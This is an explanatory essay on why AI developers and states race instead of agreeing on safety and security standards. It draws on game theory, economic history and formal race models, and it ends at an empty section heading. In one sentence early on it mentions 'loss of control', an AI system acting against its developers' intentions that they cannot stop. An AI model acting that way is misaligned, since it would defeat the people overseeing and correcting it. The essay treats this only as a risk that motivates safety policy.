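# Why states and firms fail to agree on AI safety and security standards when AI promises large military and economic advantages

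## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) promises large commercial and military advantages to whoever leads in it. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time, are competing for that lead, and several of the people running them say the work is going faster than is safe. Safety and security standards that applied to every competitor would let each take more care without falling behind. Rivals may fail to agree on such standards even when all of them would gain, a problem familiar to economists and historians of arms control.

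In January 2026, the heads of two competing AI companies discussed at Davos why it is hard to slow down. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" so that society could get the change right, though that would take coordination. Amodei thought AI might outdo people at everything in one or two years, while Hassabis thought it might take five to ten. "I prefer your timelines," Amodei told him. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, Amodei said he could not, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get.

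That same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

(One quotation from the shared session needs care. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter report from that week, has Amodei saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world". The Forum's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both give those words to Hassabis. Little hangs on it, since Amodei also said that he wished there were five to ten years.)

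Neither company slowed down as a result. Eight months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In January the journalist Robert Wright, in a newsletter quoted by New Savanna, had remarked that supporting a universal pause is easy when nobody expects the others to join. He is right, and because an insincere executive would have said and done the same things as a sincere one, the statements alone cannot show whether Hassabis and Amodei meant them. It is more useful to ask what each of them would gain or lose by stopping.

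Some developers see a risk of catastrophe because they think AI systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or that there may be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the odds depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

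### What the parties might agree on, and what it costs

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. If even one rival would rather race than see everyone slow down, the race is not a coordination failure, though it may still be terrible for the world.

A safety requirement is a rule to stop an AI system from causing harm through its own behaviour or through misuse. For example, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that developers share each new model with an American standards body 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. This is close to existing American policy, since the US has already pushed developers to submit models for testing a month before release, according to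 ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

This requirement can delay each model by up to a month, or longer if the testers find a problem. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown from one billion dollars to ten billion in 2025, which is growth of about a fifth every month. A single late launch would cost less than that, because the older models keep selling, but the figure gives an idea of what a company thinks it is giving up. The loss also depends heavily on who else has to wait. If every developer waits 30 days, each loses a month of sales from its new model, but none falls behind the others. A developer that waits alone loses those sales and also falls behind its competitors. Companies therefore have reason to prefer a common rule, a requirement that binds every competitor at once, to holding back on their own.

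A security requirement is a rule to stop outsiders or insiders from stealing or tampering with AI models, chips or research secrets. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, and work with the government against the most dangerous attackers. Amodei does not estimate what this would cost. Developers would have to pay for security staff and testers, and researchers would work more slowly because fewer of them could access the weights.

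### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium is therefore stable, but it may not be good for any of the players.

Two simple games come up often in arguments about AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates both with nuclear weapons. In the first game, two states, A and B, each decide whether to build them. Building costs 1. A state that has the weapons while its rival has none can take 2 from the rival, so it ends up at +1 and the rival at −2. If both build, neither can take anything, so each ends up at −1. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

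| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A builds** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets +1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. So A builds whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both build and get −1 each, although they would get 0 each if both refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual building is its only Nash equilibrium. Promises do not help, because A would break its promise even if it were certain that B would keep to the deal. A fine greater than 1 for building would make refraining the better choice whatever the other side does, provided that somebody can detect the building and collect the fine.

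Once both states have their weapons, each must decide whether to strike. A state under attack can always hit back, but less forcefully, because the first strike would destroy part of its arsenal. If only one state strikes, its payoff is therefore −2 and its victim's is −5. If both strike, each gets −4.

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

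If B refrains, A does best to refrain, since 0 is better than −2. If B strikes, A does best to strike, since −4 is better than −5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both refrain and one in which both strike, and both players prefer the peaceful one.

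In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating is the better choice even when the partner complies, so an agreement needs enforcement. In the stag hunt, cheating is better only if the partner is expected to cheat. As the philosophy teacher points out, a stag hunt agreement strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, though it is hard to reach that assurance.

With the numbers above, A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is above one third. If the payoff for refraining alone is −20 instead of −5, the game is still a stag hunt with the same two equilibria, but A now needs to be about 89% confident. Fear of being the only one to refrain can therefore wreck an agreement that both sides want and neither intends to break.

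Transformer called the Davos exchange a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with the same exchange but takes it to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which is a stag hunt. What the two men said fits either reading. In both games, the players prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and a player who expects its rival to race will race too. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what Hassabis would do once everyone else had stopped. Chang's question came close to asking that, and his answer, taken at face value, suggests a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, which game the firms are playing depends on how large the risk of disaster is compared with the profit from going on.

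In reality, there are more than two rivals, they choose repeatedly, and they can slow down a little instead of stopping. Repetition makes restraint easier because a player who cheats can expect others to retaliate later, unless cheating once wins the whole contest.

### Externalities and races to the bottom

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the party who decides on it, so the decider has little reason to count it. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a developer $100 million in sales and prevent $500 million in expected harm, of which $20 million would have fallen on the developer. The testing would prevent harm worth five times its cost, but the developer would lose $80 million by doing it, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

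The hazard externality is the catastrophe risk that a developer's speed imposes on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Fudenberg and Koh consider an extreme case in which the most advanced firm alone determines the risk, and a disaster permanently wipes out every firm's profits, including those of a firm that stopped long before. The leader takes into account that it would lose everything too, but ignores everyone else's losses.

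A race to the bottom requires competitors, unlike an externality, which even a monopolist can create by polluting a river. Each competitor lowers a standard because its rivals have lowered theirs, or might, until all of them reach a level that none would have chosen, often with nobody further ahead than before. Suppose one developer tests for 30 days, its rival tests for only 25, and the first then cuts its testing to 20. Each step is a small prisoner's dilemma. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers a precedent from aviation, where Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max.

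Amodei uses the term in this sense when he writes that a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. He has long hoped for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. (Semafor's summary of Hassabis uses "race-to-the-top" for something else, the scramble for the lead that makes the technology more dangerous.)

### Companies under one government, states under none

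The two tables can describe companies or countries, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their model may cover competition between the United States and China. The two cases differ in whether anyone has authority over the players and can change the numbers in the tables.

Companies in one country have a government that can enforce rules on them. Amodei wants AI law to follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. An outside party would test each powerful model, and the government could block the release of one that posed unacceptable risks. Such a law would serve the same purpose as the fine in the prisoner's dilemma. Companies would struggle to achieve the same result by private agreement, both because they distrust each other and because the law may limit how they can coordinate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's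 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

No such authority governs states. Nobody can fine the United States or China for developing AI too fast, so an agreement between them lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it. Each also has to find out for itself whether the other is complying.

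The levels are connected because a government can bind its own companies but may decline to for fear of a foreign rival. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, President Donald Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Hassabis had anticipated this problem. "But it has to be international," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025); otherwise nations would end up competing. His plan for an American standards body faces a similar problem; ITPro observes that it is unclear why companies elsewhere would submit to American approval.

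Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said at Davos that the competition would then be "between me and Demis", and that he was very confident the two of them could work that out. Ending the sales might well make a common rule for American companies easier to pass, but it would do so by holding China back. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of AI governance. The measure could therefore make an agreement between the two governments harder to reach.

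One of the governments may also not want a joint slowdown at all. Game theorists call it deadlock when the players prefer a race to mutual restraint, and then there is no coordination failure to repair. Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reason for refusing as "whoever wins AI wins". He could mean that he would race even if China offered to stop, or he could be sure that China never will. Either view would lead him to refuse a slowdown that binds only Americans. He could be talked into a joint slowdown only if he holds the second view, and how hard that would be depends on how bad he thinks losing would be.

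## What falling behind in an industrial revolution costs

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that whoever comes second loses badly. The nearest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. By 1842 China, which was much larger than Britain and had once been richer, could not keep a British fleet out of its rivers.

### Britain, China and Japan

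Chinese output per head fell from about two thirds of the British level in 1700 to less than a quarter in 1840, according to *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021), which revised the series for China. Over that period, output per head fell from about $1,030 to $600 in China and rose from about $1,560 to $2,520 in Britain. These amounts are in 1990 international dollars, which correct for differences in prices. Bare subsistence costs about $400 a year in the same dollars. Economic historians reconstruct such figures from tax registers, farm accounts, population counts and similar records.

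China's total output rose by about 74% between 1700 and 1840, but its population tripled and its farmland did not keep up. China, with 412 million people to Britain's 18 million, still produced about five times as much as Britain in 1840, down from about fifteen times in 1700.

National averages are a little unfair to China, which had rich regions larger than most European countries. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) therefore compares Britain with the Yangzi Delta, which had about as many people as France in 1600, and finds the two roughly level until about 1700. Kenneth Pomeranz, who coined the term "Great Divergence" in 2000, originally dated the break to about 1800 but has since accepted an eighteenth-century date. The Chinese figures are rough. After the economic historian Peter Solar found a fault in the data on government spending, Broadberry and colleagues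 lowered their estimates for the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) by 14% on average, though their estimates for the years after 1690 hardly changed.

The military consequence for China came in the First Opium War. In 1839 the Qing official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium from British merchants in Guangzhou, and Britain sent a fleet. Much of the fleet still moved by sail, but it included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could fight in shallow rivers and tow warships against the wind. In July 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangzi, cutting Beijing's main supply of southern grain. The Qing court made peace the next month. It ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

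Steamships explain only part of this defeat. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that Qing spending on soldiers and civil servants fell from 7.4% of output in 1690 to 2.1% in 1840. Even though the economy grew, real spending fell by almost half, while the population nearly tripled. Britain had a fifth of China's output, but its government could turn a far larger share of its output into ships and guns. China lost despite its much larger total output, a factor that matters a great deal in some arguments about AI.

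Britain used its victory to secure trade on its own terms rather than to rule China, where the Qing dynasty lasted until 1912.

Japan began from a similar position and fared much better. American warships forced it to open ports in 1853–54, and it soon had to sign unequal treaties too. Broadberry and Zhai find that Japan overtook the Yangzi Delta in output per head only after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The modernising government that took power then sent students abroad, hired foreign engineers and bought warships from British yards. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It had started about a century late but became a great power in under forty years, largely by buying and copying foreign inventions, although its people were still much poorer than the British.

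### Ten years at 30%

The gap in output per head between Britain and China opened slowly. Britain's grew by about 0.3% a year between 1700 and 1840, while China's shrank by 0.4%. AI could open a gap much faster if it speeds up growth in one country but not another.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 30%. After ten years, the slower one will have grown by a factor of 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.3, and the faster one by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, making it about ten times as large as the slower one. The ratio between them would grow as much in a little over four years as the ratio between British and Chinese incomes did in 140 years.

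The 30% figure comes from debates about "explosive growth", which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. World output has grown faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, although the steady growth per head in the richest countries over the last 150 years makes 30% look absurd. Davidson explains the long acceleration by a feedback loop that held for most of history, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a society could use its output to build chips and robots that do the work of people.

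Most economists do not expect anything like this. Even an optimistic forecast can fall far short of it. In a RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. An economy growing at 6.8% instead of 3% would be 44% ahead of its rival after ten years and about twice as large after twenty. That is a large economic lead, but it is not comparable to the advantage steamships had over war junks.

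The tenfold gap also requires the slower country to stay at 3% growth for the whole decade. If it instead reaches 30% one year after the leader, the leader's economy will be 26% larger, and will remain 26% larger as long as both keep growing at 30%.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Falling behind matters much more if growth keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its owner achieve complete world domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could reach that position by economic growth alone. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the post speculative and tentative.

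Its basic model makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If output starts at Y₀, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k is a constant that sets the pace. A country that starts ahead then pulls further ahead. The table below applies the formula to an economy of size 1 that initially grows at 10% a year and to one of size 0.8 that initially grows at 8%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
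|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in the tenth year, so it must stop holding before then. Whether one country ends up with nearly all output depends on how fast the economy is growing at that point. Forethought estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for this to happen, and considers it plausible that mature technology could allow output to double within weeks.

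Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if it went it alone, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share alone by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold. The ratio would go from one third to eight thirds, making the American share 73%.

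A leader that stopped trading would also have to do without goods it cannot make. For instance, no country can produce advanced chips alone, because they depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other places. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with over half of world output would still have over half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It might also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or withdraw gradually.

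Forethought concedes that copying is a harder problem. Followers can imitate technologies that the leader has to invent. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American system taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales by competing companies, stop spies and hackers, and keep foreigners from taking apart American products. Britain tried something similar, banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but cotton mills still spread to America and Europe.

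Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, against authoritarian countries. It sets aside the possibility that other states would use force to prevent this, which is a major limitation because some of them have nuclear weapons.

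A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks this argument gives too much weight to copying. People leak, spy and imitate at human speed, the commenter argues, so a country whose AI did research much faster could stay ahead. It would need a head start of years, or maybe only months, and it would have to be safe from attack and blockade. Under those conditions, even a small country could win. But a follower a few months behind would also have fast AI and could use it to copy the leader. If software then stopped improving while factories still took years to build, the follower would have time to catch up.

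### Research, cyber operations and weapons

AI might give a state a military advantage directly, without first making its economy larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews several ways this could happen, most of which start with automated research. AI systems that help design better ones could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds the next one faster. This could end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

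A few months' lead would matter much more if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think is likely unless there is a collective slowdown in AI development. A seven-month lead would then be worth almost six years at the old pace, and armed forces have lost wars with smaller technological gaps than that. But the comparison overstates the leader's advantage because, as sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out, even brilliant ideas for weapons have to go through procurement and production.

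Cyber operations avoid some of that delay because software needs no factory. A state could break into its rival's networks in peacetime and wait, so that the rival entered a crisis without knowing its systems no longer worked. AI might also help attackers design biological weapons. The greatest concern is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A state that could find and destroy every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down every missile, would no longer have to fear retaliation.

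In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not make a disarming strike on a nuclear-armed state possible. Such a strike is immensely complicated and has to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. The defender can cheaply spoil it by deploying decoys, moving its launchers at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and finding other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon therefore expects that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction, a danger that the United States and China would share.

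His argument is strong for the next few generations of AI but weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can list the countermeasures to a weapon that nobody has thought of. The attacker would still need to be nearly certain of success, because it would lose ten cities if ten of the defender's several hundred warheads got through.

### Why being first may matter less

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains in national power come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve work in almost every industry. These gains take decades, and they are largest for the country that spreads the technologies most widely across its economy, whether or not it invented them. Ding disputes the usual account, in which a country becomes powerful by dominating a new industry,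 such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

Ding's best evidence comes from countries that led in prominent industries but did not become the leading economy. Germany dominated chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy because it applied machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan overtook America in important parts of electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs, but it never did, partly because American businesses made wider use of computers. He attributes the difference to the supply of ordinary engineers and technicians, which depends on a country's schools and training more than on its star scientists.

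Britain's rise fits this pattern reasonably well. Broadberry and Zhai attribute almost all the growth in British output per head from the 1690s to the 1830s to more efficient use of labour, land and capital. The causes they list include inventions, new markets, better organisation and the move from farming to industry. No single machine gave Britain its lead, and delaying any one machine by a few months would hardly show in the growth figures.

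Ding's theory implies that a month of safety testing before release should set a country back very little, because its hospitals, factories and offices will take years to make full use of the model anyway. It also implies that a safety requirement could set the country back a great deal if it made AI difficult for ordinary businesses to adopt.

The main reason to doubt that the pattern will hold is that sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could itself supply the skills that Ding identifies as the bottleneck in adopting new technologies. Adoption could then take years instead of decades, though businesses would still have to reorganise and buy equipment. Ding's cases also concern economic leadership over several decades, so they would do little to reassure a government that fears a disarming strike next year.

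*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Other rich states catch up quickly when money is the main obstacle, but fewer manage it when the main obstacle is reorganisation. A lead can then last, though the inventor does not always hold it. Britain, for example, built the first aircraft carriers during the First World War, but by 1941 Japan and the United States used them better.

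Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article for the *Texas National Security Review*, where he compared AI to the combustion engine rather than to any one weapon. If military AI comes mostly from commercial products, rivals will get it soon and the first state to use it will not stay ahead for long. Rivals will find it harder to copy if it depends on specialised military research. Frontier models have so far been commercial products that require enormous spending on compute, so his theory suggests that a second rich state should be able to follow. But even the best model will not make an army more effective if its general staff refuses to change.

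Measurements of the gap between existing models support the view that copying is fast. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one index, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The two averages cover different sets of models, so they are not directly comparable.

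In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a model that "reasons" at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Forethought observes that OpenAI's announcement alone, which included a graph of performance rising with computing time, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also train their models on the answers of any system whose developer sells access to it.

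These lags are limited evidence. They compare released models, and a company may have a much better one that it hasn't released. Followers' models can also do better on well-known tests than in daily use. Above all, a seven-month lag while humans do most of the research is a poor guide to the lag once AI does most of it. The leader could then stop publishing and selling, and keep its best systems for itself.

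### What a state must believe in order to refuse

The size of a lead, how long it lasts and whether the leader can make it permanent are separate questions, though people who speak of "winning" AI often conflate them. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons in history. Its monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not use that time to gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first and had just finished fighting a world war.

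Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and then follows the same growth path. If AI raises growth from 3% to 30%, the delay makes the American economy about 15% larger relative to China's than it would otherwise be. For the same delay to produce a tenfold gap, output would have to double about every nine weeks. Forethought considers such speeds possible eventually, but a government that counts on them is relying on the fastest growth forecasts. Without such growth, it would need a lead that grows to years or a weapon that works within months.

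Whether that is enough to justify refusing a safety standard depends on what the standard achieves. Imagine a common rule that requires a month of testing and cuts the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. At 30% growth, a month's delay costs about 2% of output. If the rival cheats and saves itself the month, the honest state also ends up about 2% behind. A government that regards catastrophe as the loss of everything should accept both costs, since five percentage points of that risk are worth more. (If the tests cut the risk by only one point, it could reasonably refuse on economic grounds alone.)

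The answer changes if being a month behind could mean permanent subjection. A government that considers subjection as bad as catastrophe should refuse the rule once it believes the rival's cheating would raise the chance of subjection by more than about five percentage points. Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone could reach this conclusion if it thinks the rival could cheat unnoticed and make the resulting lead permanent before the government could catch up.

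The belief can have this effect even if it is false. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that if a state fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it, the fear can lead to preventive war even if the rival could never do so. Some American officials already take AI's potential advantages very seriously. According to Rendall and colleagues, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the government fund a Manhattan Project-style race to human-level AI.

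If a state agrees that a rule would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe, fear of losing the race makes it rational to reject the rule only if the state believes that someone could turn a lead into lasting dominance before others could copy or counter it. A large or long lead is not enough on its own. If the state expects rivals to catch up within months and nuclear deterrence to hold until then, that fear is not a good reason to refuse.

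## How competition lowers spending on safety

A developer that fears coming second has a reason to refuse safety rules, and to spend less on safety even when nobody has proposed a rule. Economists and game theorists have modelled this choice by letting each competitor decide alone how much speed to give up for safety. In most of their models, competition makes developers more reckless, but the models differ on how strong the effect is and whether it grows as more competitors join.

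### A race in which skimping helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk, because nobody uses their AIs.

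Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as a government would if it regarded subjection to a rival as no better than catastrophe.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all of them choose the same s. One team now considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. Its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

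se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety. With e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose s = 1/5, which raises the risk to 80%. Adding teams does not change what a team gains by cutting safety, but it lowers the expected harm to that team, because its own safety level matters only if it wins. With five teams, each wins only one race in five.

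Less enmity between the teams lowers the risk. When enmity (e) is 0.5, two teams have no reason to skimp on safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because the teams then tend to differ more in capability and skimping rarely changes who wins.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at e = 1:

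| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Suppose everyone knows that the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up once s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. When e = 1, losing is worth nothing, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while a leader that is barely ahead chooses almost none. Teams that don't know how close the race is don't cut safety in this way when it is close.

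This result counts against the hope that openness will calm the competition. A published test score lets each developer see how close its rivals are, and may frighten the leader into hurrying. However, the result applies only to information about capability. It does not cover information about whether rivals have kept their promises, because the teams in this model make none.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

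Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more competitors raises the risk of catastrophe. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If a single firm owned all the industry's resources, working faster would only bring AGI sooner. When the same resources are divided among several firms, working faster also helps each firm reach AGI before the others, so each shifts resources from safety to speed. The industry then moves faster with the same total resources, and catastrophe is more likely when AGI arrives.

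A year earlier, Mattias Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). He found that two players are the worst case, at least when the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. In his model, every player uses its technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player. A player slightly less restrained than the others therefore endangers itself whether it wins or loses. Relaxing restraint is also less likely to change who wins when there are many players. If all players start level, the effect on a player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which gives 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

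Two models disagree about whether more competitors make an AI race more dangerous, because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a losing team's AI harms nobody, so each team risks less by being reckless when there are more teams. In Polborn's model, a losing developer can still destroy everyone. Polborn's assumption fits today's frontier developers better, since several of them run powerful systems at the same time. The difference matters for the United States and China because a race between two is the least dangerous kind in Armstrong's model and the most dangerous in Polborn's.

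Polborn also finds that every player ends up at the same level of restraint and that the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. If one player is already taking a large risk, a careful rival that holds back lowers its own chance of winning without removing the danger, so it relaxes too. When a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, all players drop all restraint, even if they value victory far less than survival.

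Polborn's historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the physicists calculated a figure slightly below that. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real question was how likely the physicists' theory was to be wrong. He suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate.

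### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Firms may keep racing to build AGI even when they expect it to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the number of firms passes a threshold. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

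Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that gets it first, and a catastrophe costs every firm 400. If two firms race, the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Each has an even chance of the prize if all goes well, so each expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 400 = −85. Even a firm that was certain to come first would expect −50. If one firm withdraws and the other carries on more slowly, the risk falls only to 25%, and the firm that withdrew expects −100. Both therefore keep racing, although both would get 0 if they stopped together. (With these numbers neither would race alone, so the game is a stag hunt.)

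The size of the loss from a catastrophe still matters a little here. If it were above 700 instead of 400, a firm would withdraw, because the five percentage points of risk it adds would outweigh its chance at the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case in which the size of the loss deters no one. Every player faces the same expected loss whether it deploys now or waits, so the loss does not affect its choice. This would happen in the example if the risk were 30% whether one firm raced or two. A developer that is sure someone else will build the same dangerous system can therefore sincerely warn of extinction and keep building.

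In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more chips and money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical number. More resources make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but can make it safer when there are few and AGI is worth having, presumably because a firm that expects to profit wants to survive to enjoy the profits. Restricting compute alone could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

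Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to race. This could help explain why executives call for a slowdown while spending billions to develop AI faster.

### Separating the contest from the hazard externality

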